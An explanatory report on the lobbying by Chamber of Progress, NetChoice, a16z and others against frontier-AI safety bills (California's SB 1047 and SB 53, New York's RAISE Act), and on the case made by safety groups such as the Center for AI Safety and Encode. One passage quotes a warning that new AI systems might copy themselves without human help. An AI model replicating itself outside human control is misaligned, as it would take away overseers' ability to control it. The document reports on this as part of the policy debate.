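# Chamber of Progress and its allies and opponents over AI safety laws

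## Chamber of Progress, the other groups and the three state bills

Chamber of Progress is an American trade association that describes itself as center-left. Companies fund it to argue for their shared interests before governments and the public. Since 2024 it has opposed state bills on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them. Most of the fighting has been over SB 1047 and SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. Other trade associations and two well-known startup investors have worked against one or more of these bills. Two nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety and Encode, have been among the main supporters.

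### Chamber of Progress and its funders

Adam Kovacevich incorporated Chamber of Progress in November 2020 and launched it on March 29, 2021. He had led Google's policy and external affairs team, run government relations for the scooter company Lime and worked for Democrats in Congress, according to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021). Thirteen companies paid to join at the start, including Amazon, Facebook, Twitter and Uber. Three of the thirteen (Google, Waymo and Wing) were Alphabet subsidiaries. Kovacevich promised the group would work on income inequality, the social safety net and climate change as well as the industry's usual concerns, such as competition law.

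When the group launched, Democrats held the White House and both houses of Congress, and Axios interpreted the launch as an example of lobbies following power. The group still seeks support from Democrats. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that in November 2026 the group called on the new Congress, in which Democrats take over the majority in January, to set those standards.

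The companies that fund Chamber of Progress, which it calls corporate partners, have changed since its launch. In October 2025, *Progressive Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* (Dayen, 2025) listed partners including Airbnb, Amazon, Apple, Coinbase, Google, Intuit, Midjourney, Nvidia, Ripple, Uber and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Meta and Twitter were by then past partners. The group took in $29.9 million in 2022 and $8.6 million in 2023, the last years for which Dayen found public tax returns. It has had a policy of not disclosing what each company pays, so outsiders cannot tell which companies account for the drop.

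One firm on that list, a16z, also fought the California and New York bills in its own name, so one of Chamber of Progress's allies is also one of its funders. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) also listed a16z as a member in August 2025, and the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of corporate influence on government, still described the two as partners in July 2026.

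Chamber of Progress maintains that its funding partners have no "vote on or veto over" its positions, and that it does not speak for individual partner companies (*Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). Kovacevich told Axios in 2021 that companies would not sit on the board either, and that this set the group apart from others in Washington. Denying partners a vote or veto limits their formal power, but it limits their influence less, because the staff know that a company can stop paying if it dislikes the group's positions.

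Critics have called the group a corporate front from the beginning. Mother Jones, in *An Ex-Google Lobbyist Who Backed Jim Jordan ...* (2021), described its apparent strategy as backing parts of the Democratic agenda to fend off regulation of technology companies. Sarah Miller, who ran the American Economic Liberties Project, an antimonopoly group, called Chamber of Progress astroturf, meaning a corporate campaign that passes for a popular one. Dayen noted that several of Kovacevich's colleagues and board members had also worked at Google, and that leaked emails showed that the company and the group continued to coordinate.

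Calling Chamber of Progress a "front" seems too strong if the word implies hidden backers, because the group names its partners. It has taken at least one position that would have cost them money, supporting higher corporate taxes in 2021. But it has tended to side with its partners on rules aimed at their own businesses. It opposed the antitrust bills of 2021 and efforts in California to make rideshare drivers employees. In October 2025 Dayen reported that the group had asked the Trump administration to intervene in copyright suits against AI companies, while authors and artists were suing Google, Meta and Midjourney, all past or present backers. One would expect this pattern from a trade association, whatever its party leaning.

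### The other groups

Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) are all 501(c)(6) nonprofits, according to a joint brief they filed in October 2024 in an appeal between the device maker AliveCor and Apple (NetChoice, 2024). Section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code covers business leagues, which have no shareholders, may lobby freely and need not publish their funders' names.

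The groups also work together on many issues besides AI safety, though not always with the same partners. Chamber of Progress and NetChoice led a brief for the AI company Anthropic in a copyright case. TechNet, which calls itself a national, bipartisan network of technology chief executives and senior executives, led another brief in a copyright case against Anthropic, and CCIA joined it.

The investors are a different kind of ally. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that says it backs technology companies at every stage. The Revolving Door Project counts more than 142 AI companies in its portfolio, including OpenAI. The firm spent $6.24 million of its own money on federal lobbying from 2023 to 2025, on AI, digital assets and other matters. Its politics fit poorly with Chamber of Progress's label. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, came out for Donald Trump in July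 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported their plans to donate. They argue on behalf of startups, which the firm calls "little tech."

Both founders also fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates of both parties who favor the AI industry. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. April 2026 filings showed $25 million from the pair, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). The Revolving Door Project later counted $50 million from the firm and another $25 million from Andreessen personally.

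| Group | What it is | Who pays for it | Political leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | Trade association for online businesses. It often sues states over internet laws. | Member companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta | Free-market; Dayen calls it right-leaning |
| CCIA | Trade association for computing and internet companies, dating from 1972 | Member companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta | No party label; argues for open markets and competition |
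| TechNet | Trade association of technology executives, active in Washington and the states | Member companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google | Bipartisan by its own description |
| a16z | Venture capital firm with large holdings in AI and cryptocurrency. It lobbies in its own name. | Investors in its funds, and the returns on its holdings | Founders backed Trump in 2024; its super PAC money goes to both parties |
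| Y Combinator | Startup accelerator: it buys small stakes in very young companies and trains their founders. | Investors in its funds, and the returns on its stakes | No party label; speaks for startups |
| American Innovators Network | Advocacy group that began work in 2025. It lobbies against state AI laws and for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. | a16z is a backer | No party label; favors light regulation |
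| Center for AI Safety | San Francisco research nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Its Action Fund is a separate arm that lobbies. | Donors, notably Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Nonpartisan |
| Encode | Youth-led advocacy group that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 as Encode Justice. It began with campaigns against biased algorithms. | Foundations, including the Omidyar Network | Nonpartisan, with roots in civil rights activism |

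Companies that the bills would regulate, or investors in those companies, fund most of the opposition, while philanthropists with their own convictions about AI risk fund the two safety groups. These funding sources do not settle whether either side's arguments are right.

### The three bills

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped draft and promote it from outside the legislature. Its final text covered developers of any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million substantially retraining such a model.

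The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm," which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon made with a model's help, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and other harms of similar severity. Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and build in a way to shut it down fully. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required outside audits, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours and protection for whistleblowers.

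An earlier version of the bill went further, requiring a "positive safety determination" before training began. A May 2024 coalition letter published by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) objected to this requirement. Wiener dropped it before the final vote.

Only the state attorney general could seek the main penalties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that meant $10 million and then $30 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

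In 2025 Wiener introduced a new bill, **SB 53**, based mainly on disclosure. In its letter of support, Encode (2025) traced the bill's design to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, written by a group that Newsom set up in 2024 under Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The report recommended more openness about companies' safety practices, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, but it did not endorse any particular bill.

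SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law omits the core of SB 1047, a general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

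Late amendments softened the bill further. They cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let developers keep risk assessments of models for internal use private, with confidential summaries going to the emergency office. Cities and counties were barred from writing their own frontier rules, a restriction companies generally want. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

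New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. That version resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It required them to write a safety protocol and report incidents within 72 hours, and it forbade them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

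Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it early the next year, a common practice in New York. The agreed changes brought it close to California's law. The amended version covers developers with revenue above $500 million, relies on published safety frameworks and drops the ban on release. It keeps the 72-hour deadline, adds an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Revolving Door Project notes that the narrowing followed lobbying by a16z, OpenAI and others. The timing alone doesn't show how much the lobbying achieved, since Hochul also had California's new law to copy.

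### Formal positions and joint letters

In California, an organization records its position on a bill by sending a letter to the committee that is about to hear it. The SIIA coalition's May 2024 letter is typical, with a heading that gives the committee, the bill, the hearing date and the position, "OPPOSE – AS AMENDED APRIL 30, 2024." The position includes the amendment date because it applies to one version of the bill, and a group may change its position when the text changes. Committee staff then list supporters and opponents in the analysis that legislators receive before the hearing, where the groups may also testify.

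A group that would drop its opposition if specific changes were made can register as "oppose unless amended." The Assembly's September analysis of SB 53 lists CCIA and TechNet that way and Chamber of Progress as simply opposed. These positions have no legal force, but a bill's author can learn from them which groups might be won over and what changes that would take. New York's practice is less formal, with groups circulating memoranda of support or opposition to legislators.

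An organization that signs a joint letter endorses the request and, at least publicly, the reasoning. It does not have to pay for a campaign, stay in the coalition or take the same position on the next bill. A trade association's signature also does not bind its members, so Google and Apple were not taking a position when Chamber of Progress and seven others asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter that NetChoice (2024) published.

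Joint texts also hide differences in emphasis. In Chamber of Progress's own letter that April, O'Boyle (2024), its senior director for technology policy, praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster before opposing the bill as a whole. Groups that did not sign were not necessarily neutral, either. The firm a16z did not sign the August letter, but the Revolving Door Project found that it paid a California lobbying company $129,750 in 2023 and 2024 to work against SB 1047.

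## The industry letters against SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

Chamber of Progress came out against SB 1047 about a month after Scott Wiener introduced it. In a March 11, 2024 letter to the state Senate's Judiciary Committee, Chamber of Progress (2024) objected that the bill regulated the developers of AI models. If someone does harm with an AI tool, the group wrote, the law should instead deal with that user or with the harmful application.

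Its best argument was against the "positive safety determination" that the bill then required before training. A developer had to rule out hazardous capabilities, including any that would appear only after outside experts had modified the model to bring them out. The developer therefore had to vouch for a model that did not exist yet and for changes other people might later make to it. Chamber of Progress called this effectively impossible and suspected that the bill's real aim was to halt development. Two weeks later the California Chamber of Commerce, a general business lobby unrelated to Chamber of Progress despite the similar name, made the point more precisely in a letter that CCIA (2024) published. Developers find out what a model can do by training and testing it, but under the bill they could not start training until they had made the determination. Wiener later dropped the requirement,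 so this objection probably had some force.

Chamber of Progress also complained that the bill favored large incumbents, because it treated existing models and their derivatives more leniently than new models built from scratch. If so, the bill would have helped some of the group's own funders, including Google. In the same letter, the group dismissed the dangers the bill addressed as "speculative fiction" with no basis in reality, but offered no evidence for that.

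### The joint veto letter of August 2024

Chamber of Progress announced the joint letter on August 28, 2024, as the Assembly prepared to take up the bill, so the signers were asking Newsom to veto a bill the legislature had not yet passed. Some passages, including one that calls California's tech economy "one of a kind," repeat the March letter almost word for word, so Chamber of Progress probably wrote at least part of the draft.

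The eight signers were:

- Bay Area Council and Silicon Valley Leadership Group, two regional business associations
- Chamber of Progress
- Context Fund, whose own analysis of the bill the letter cites
- Engine, which speaks for startups
- NetChoice
- R Street Institute and TechFreedom, two free-market policy groups

The signers, who described themselves as coming "from across the ideological spectrum," ranged from the center-left to the free-market right and included no labor or consumer groups.

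In the letter NetChoice (2024) published, the signers acknowledged that supporters had amended the bill in good faith, but argued that no amendment could fix its basic fault, which was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. By then the bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" against critical harm. The signers objected that developers cannot control what users do with a product, and quoted eight members of California's congressional delegation who made the same point. They added that the legislature was already advancing bills to hold bad actors directly responsible.

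The California Chamber asked whether, under the same standard, it could ever be reasonable for a developer to go ahead if it can never fully rule out that a third party will misuse a model. Courts settle such questions in ordinary negligence cases without demanding certainty. But no court had done so for a frontier model, and a company's lawyers could fairly worry about their company being the first case.

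The signers then called the harms "entirely theoretical," noting that nobody had yet used a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build applications) to cause mass casualties. They also cited academic research finding that large language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and so pose no existential threat. That research has little bearing on SB 1047, which was mostly about people using a model to do damage, because a model does not need to teach itself to help someone make a weapon.

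The signers weighed these harms against costs they called "all too real," though they did not estimate the cost of compliance. They were more specific about the bill's uncertain scope. A state agency could revise the definition of a covered model, and the cost threshold depended on the "average market prices of cloud compute." Large customers rarely pay average prices because they negotiate terms, incentives and discounts that outsiders do not see. A developer might pay $80 million under a private contract for computing that the state valued at $110 million, which is above the $100 million threshold. This is a real but narrow drafting problem, and a legislature could fix it without abandoning the bill.

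The signers gave less support for their comparison with Europe. They noted that Gerard de Graaf, a European Union official, had described SB 1047 as essential to aligning California's policy with Europe's. They blamed European rules for the weakness of Europe's technology sector and warned that some of the bill's mandates, which they did not specify, went beyond even the EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence.

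Finally, they complained that the legislature had reduced CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, to a feasibility study. CalCompute was the only part of the bill that Chamber of Progress had praised.

### The joint letter against the RAISE Act

Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and seven others wrote to the leaders of New York's legislature on May 12, 2025, a month before the RAISE Act passed. R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) lists the others as CCIA, Engine, R Street, TechFreedom, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), the Business Software Alliance and Neil Chilson. Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, signed as an individual.

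The New York letter repeated the complaint about liability made in California. Its signers compared holding a developer responsible for others' misuse to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident on the road. But they gave more space to alternatives than the August signers had. They said states should pass targeted rules against specific misuses of AI, enforce existing laws, support research into AI safety and alignment, and encourage good practice in the industry. This brief program developed the August letter's demand to regulate misuse and not the model, which had served mostly as a criticism of SB 1047.

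Several other arguments were new:

- The bill required annual independent audits, which the signers thought large companies could absorb more easily than newcomers. They counted more than 2,000 AI startups in New York.
- It tied fines to a developer's spending on computing and to its headcount, and so penalized the resources that research needs.
- It could reach developers anywhere in the country, whether or not they had direct business ties to New York.
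- It exempted Empire AI, the state's computing project for university research. If models are inherently dangerous, the signers asked, why exempt any of them?
- Its supporters had not shown that the benefits would exceed the costs.

The Empire AI point shows an inconsistency, but the obvious remedy would be to drop the exemption. The version that passed in June set flat maximum fines, so legislators had changed the formula by then, though not necessarily because of the letter.

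NetChoice also wrote alone to Governor Hochul, five days after its allies lost in the legislature. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025), NetChoice's policy director, warned of a patchwork of conflicting state laws. He also argued that the bill compels speech, and so conflicts with the First Amendment, by requiring companies to describe how they would reduce the risk of critical harm. He cited as precedent *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the group's challenge to a California law on children's online safety. The First Amendment argument is much broader than the complaint about liability, because it would also threaten laws that only require companies to disclose their safety practices.

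Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and CCIA were allies in court before frontier models became an issue in the states. Chamber of Progress' *Other Resources*, a list of its filings and letters, includes a March 2023 brief in *NetChoice v. Bonta* and a November 2022 brief supporting a petition by NetChoice and CCIA to the Supreme Court.

### The California Chamber's coalition

CCIA did not sign the August veto letter, and TechNet signed neither joint letter, but both opposed SB 1047 through the California Chamber of Commerce. They signed the letters it sent in March and September 2024, while Chamber of Progress signed neither. The California Chamber also circulated a "vote no" alert to Assembly members in August.

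| Signer | Joint letter on SB 1047, Aug. 2024 | Joint letter on RAISE, May 2025 | California Chamber on SB 1047, Mar. 2024 | California Chamber on SB 1047, Sept. 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| NetChoice | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Engine, R Street, TechFreedom | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bay Area Council, Context Fund | Yes | No | No | No |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Yes | No | No | Yes |
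| CCIA | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SIIA | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Business Software Alliance | No | Yes | No | No |
| Neil Chilson (personally) | No | Yes | No | No |
| TechNet | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| National Venture Capital Association | No | No | No | Yes |
| a16z, Y Combinator | No | No | No | No |

Silicon Valley Leadership Group was the only signer of both veto requests. The other signers probably split because each group used the coalition it already belonged to. A quarrel seems less likely, since Chamber of Progress and TechNet both signed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter for NAIRR Authorization*, which asked Congress to authorize a national AI research resource.

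The two camps argued differently, with the California Chamber focusing less on whether the harms were real and more on how the bill would work. In its September letter, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that data center operators would have to collect customers' personal data and predict whether those customers meant to deploy a covered model. It thought the definition of critical harm was broad enough to include automated phishing. It also argued that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger, so the bill burdened responsible developers of large models and left cheaper, more efficient but harmful models unchecked.

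The California Chamber's coalition was also more willing to compromise. The August letter contained no offer to support a similar measure, but the coalition told Newsom that it might support one the following year, through an executive order or a new bill, perhaps based on the standards that the federal AI Safety Institute was drafting.

### The investors' campaigns

Y Combinator circulated an open letter against SB 1047 in June 2024. More than 140 AI companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The signatories argued that developers should not be held responsible for other people's misuse and that fixed thresholds would soon be out of date. They also argued that the shutdown requirement could amount to a ban on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify, and that the wording was so vague that judges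 could interpret it however they liked.

The founders' letter claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) traced this claim to a clause that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing. An honest mistake is not perjury, so the claim was wrong as worded.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a more careful version of the argument in a 14-page letter to Wiener on August 2, signed only by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The firm acknowledged that perjury requires willfulness, but pointed out that executives would have to swear to estimates of how likely and how large a disaster might be. It argued that lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, making the filings useless (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

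The letter also disputed the promise that the bill would spare startups. Ramaswamy wrote that many AI startups had already raised well over $100 million, and that the draft set no cost floor for modified copies of covered models, so a small company that adapted someone else's open model might fall under the law. The final text set a $10 million floor for retraining, which addressed much of this concern. Amendments that month also removed the perjury penalty.

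Ramaswamy objected on constitutional grounds that the bill could apply to developers that did no business in California. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. He argued that this bill's benefits were close to nothing because federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. That reasoning overlooks the bill's purpose, which was to make developers take precautions before an attack, whereas criminal law punishes the attacker afterward.

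Besides writing letters, the firm hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, and it urged voters to lobby against the bill. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely accused the firm of repeatedly misleading the public, for instance by saying developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be misused. The bill at that point required "reasonable assurance," which it defined as less than full certainty.

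Chamber of Progress has no known joint letter or campaign with a16z or Y Combinator against SB 1047. They seem to have worked in parallel, with a16z also funding Chamber of Progress as a corporate partner. Some campaigns did share text. NVCA (2024), the venture capital association, told an Assembly committee on August 6 that the bill would have "severe unintended consequences that could stifle innovation," and the sentence appears word for word in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*. Either one group copied the other or both worked from a common draft.

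### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a month after the joint letter. The reasons he gave resemble the California Chamber's arguments more than those of Chamber of Progress and its cosigners.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to singling out models by size and cost because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. The California Chamber had made this argument in March and September, but the joint letter does not include it. The California Chamber had also raised his other main complaint, about high-risk settings, and Chamber of Progress had come close to it in its March letter by asking for rules on harmful applications.

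Newsom rejected the joint letter's central claim that the harms were theoretical. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also thought that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, contrary to what the California Chamber wanted. He did not mention cloud prices, the EU, CalCompute or open-source models.

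Newsom and the letters still agreed on some points. He opened with the number of leading AI companies in California, as many of the letters had, and worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. He pointed to more than a dozen bills he had just signed on specific, known risks, much as the signers of the joint letter had recommended. But he could have reached these views on his own. In May, three months before the joint letter, he had already warned lawmakers against chasing a "shiny object," and the California Chamber quoted the phrase back to him in September.

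Other pressure may have mattered more. Members of the state's congressional delegation wrote to Newsom on August 15 that methods for managing AI risk were "still in their infancy," according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi called the bill "ill informed." The joint signers and the California Chamber then used these Democrats' words in their own appeals. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, noted that observers saw the congressional opposition and lobbying by technology and venture capital firms as key factors in the veto. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which supported the bill, described a16z as loud but perhaps not the opponent with the most political clout.

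The letters probably helped mainly by giving a Democratic governor respectable reasons for a decision he was already leaning toward. Chamber of Progress was useful because a center-left group's signature made the opposition look less like a business lobby, though it is hard to say how much this mattered.

### Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act

In New York, the industry's letters failed at first. Supporters had written 73 of the 79 letters legislators received, according to San Francisco Public Press, and both houses passed the RAISE Act. But a New York governor can hold a bill until the end of the year and bargain over changes, which gave opponents six more months.

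The RAISE Act's opponents spent heavily while Governor Hochul was deciding on the bill. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the American Innovators Network, which a16z backs, spent more than $300,000 against AI regulation in the state during 2025. The network also sent New Yorkers text messages against the bill. Leading the Future, a super PAC that a16z helps fund, released an ad attacking Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress. Dayen found that the investor Ron Conway and the trade group Tech:NYC held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores also held one for her, which raised about $250,000.

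In the second week of December, Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with the text of California's SB 53, almost unchanged. The switch from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold would let well-funded companies with little revenue escape the heaviest duties. Her version would also drop the ban on release and cap fines at $1 million, even for repeat violations. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, and would generally have to do so only once harm had occurred. Lapowsky reported that Hochul also cut a clause on smaller models trained with the help of larger ones, which legislators had included to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek.

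Legislators recovered some of this before Hochul signed the bill. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), they restored the 72-hour deadline, required a report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and made developers describe their safety measures in detail. They did not restore the computing threshold or the ban on release.

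The 72-hour deadline covers fewer events than it first appears to. The bill that Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in January 2026 to carry out the deal replaces "safety incident" with "critical safety incident," which San Francisco Public Press reads as covering most events only after someone has been hurt. The original would have required a company to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, as soon as the company learned of the theft, but the amendment would require a report only if death or injury followed.

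It is harder to establish whether the lobbying caused the rewrite. One person who had seen Hochul's draft told Lapowsky that "the super PAC scared her," which is an informed guess. Hochul's spokesperson said donations do not affect the governor's decisions. Dayen noted that Tech:NYC had publicly asked for a bill closer to California's, and that Hochul proposed one. Yet Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language and Hochul went further than the group had asked. Gounardes confirmed that Hochul's office insisted on the California approach and that he could not change its position. Lobbying in Sacramento had already softened the California text, so companies benefited from that lobbying again in Albany.

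The rewrite still did not give the signers of the May 2025 letter their main request, because New York's law continues to place duties on model developers rather than on people who misuse models. Its new scope does exempt most startups, which the signers had said they wanted to protect, and dropping the release ban removed much of the regime they had called a barrier to entry. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward reducing the patchwork of state laws. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for her amendments but complained that the patchwork had grown.

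## The safety groups' case and their answers to the industry

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047 mainly to make AI companies' existing promises legally binding. In July 2023 leading developers made several promises to the White House that no law obliged them to keep. They said they would test models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons, involve outside experts in the testing, and protect the weights of unreleased models.

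Wiener got the idea for a bill at gatherings in San Francisco where researchers and entrepreneurs discussed the future of AI. Astral Codex Ten credits the bill's three sponsors with many of its specifics.

### Why the sponsors distrusted voluntary commitments

Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Action Fund, saw a collective action problem. In Luisa Rodriguez's interview *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047*, he said that companies left to themselves will put profit and quick releases ahead of safety. He thought executives who ask for regulation often want the government to require every company to do what theirs already does, and to let them certify their own compliance.

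Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, also warned that companies' commitments might shift as their leaders changed and competition grew. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported a similar point from Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks said that most companies were already testing their models to comply with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but that a later administration could rescind it. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

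Some of the distrust came from inside the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. The Markup reported that he believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. That seems doubtful, because Wiener wrote in July 2024 that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations, the bill's threshold. The episode is still some evidence that companies break their own rules.

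The sponsors also wanted to act before a disaster. Calvin argued that AI was improving too fast for legislatures to wait for clear proof of danger. He compared the cost of safety testing to fire insurance, which people buy without being certain their house will burn down. He also suggested that companies would owe nothing if the risks turned out not to be real. Rodriguez objected that compliance would cost money either way. Calvin conceded this but thought the cost was small compared with that of training a model.

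The youth group Encode Justice drew on its members' experience of social media. In August 2024, Encode's Sunny Gandhi replied to Nancy Pelosi and eight other House Democrats who opposed the bill in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi wrote that young activists had warned about technology companies for years while Congress did little, and that this time they wanted rules before the harm occurred. Gandhi agreed with the members that deepfakes and misinformation needed laws too, but saw no reason to choose between addressing present and future dangers.

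The House Democrats had argued that the science of testing was too immature for a law. Gandhi answered that the bill required only reasonable care, and that many top labs had already agreed to such testing. Their agreement shows that companies can run tests, but not that the tests reliably find dangerous abilities. Gandhi also denied that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. The March version of the bill had required them to follow applicable guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so the House Democrats may have had that version in mind.

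Supporters overstated their case when they claimed that SB 1047 merely made existing promises binding. The 2023 commitments did not forbid companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, or require them to build a way to shut it down. An industry coalition that included the Association of National Advertisers correctly told the state Senate that SB 1047 reached further than any voluntary commitment. The claim fits SB 53 better. Encode AI (2025), as the group now calls itself, said when promoting that bill that putting the commitments into law would "level the playing field" among developers.

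By 2026 the two groups wanted more than disclosure. On September 16 they and other organizations asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signers called companies' recent promises of transparency a step forward, but thought the companies would still decide how far that transparency went.

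### Exchanges with Chamber of Progress

Chamber of Progress and the two safety groups argued mainly through opposing filings on the same bills. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2 hearing, includes statements from both sides. Chamber of Progress dismissed "imagined threats of machines run amok." The Center for AI Safety cited a warning from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that it was "no longer obvious" that new systems would be unable to cause catastrophic harm or copy themselves without human help.

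The committee's staff sided with the Center for AI Safety on this point. They wrote that Chamber of Progress contradicted public statements by industry leaders and prominent academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who backed the bill. But they gave more weight to the complaint that it was unworkable, and suggested that Wiener define the bill's terms and the required guidance more clearly.

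Chamber of Progress answered Wiener by name in an undated campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Wiener had denied that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse, and the group replied that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. This reply did not address his point about honest mistakes. Under the version before the Senate in April, a developer that made a good-faith error counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the rules.

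The same page lists a16z, CCIA, TechNet and R Street among the bill's opponents.

Wiener's letter to a16z and Y Combinator appeared on the sponsors' campaign site. He complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal, although he had approached Y Combinator for advice in 2023. He also rejected the warning, which Chamber of Progress shared, that companies would flee California. The bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, so companies could not avoid it by moving their headquarters. Calvin thought the courts would probably allow this. He cited the Supreme Court's decision to uphold California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cruelly small cages, even when farmers raised them in other states, though he acknowledged that the case was close.

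### Accusations about money

The sharpest attacks on the safety groups' funding came from people outside Chamber of Progress. Goldman reported that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things." EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put much of its money into AI risk. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI* accused "Doomer billionaires" of paying the Center for AI Safety's salaries.

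The center does depend on such donors, notably Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while supporting a bill that Musk later praised. But the bill would likely have applied to xAI, so Musk's support may have gone against his company's immediate interests.

Encode has faced similar charges over its work in other states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported that Encode commissioned a poll in Utah that found broad support for a bill it backed, then cited the results in mass texts to voters. The American Innovators Network, on the other side, also texted New Yorkers about the RAISE Act.

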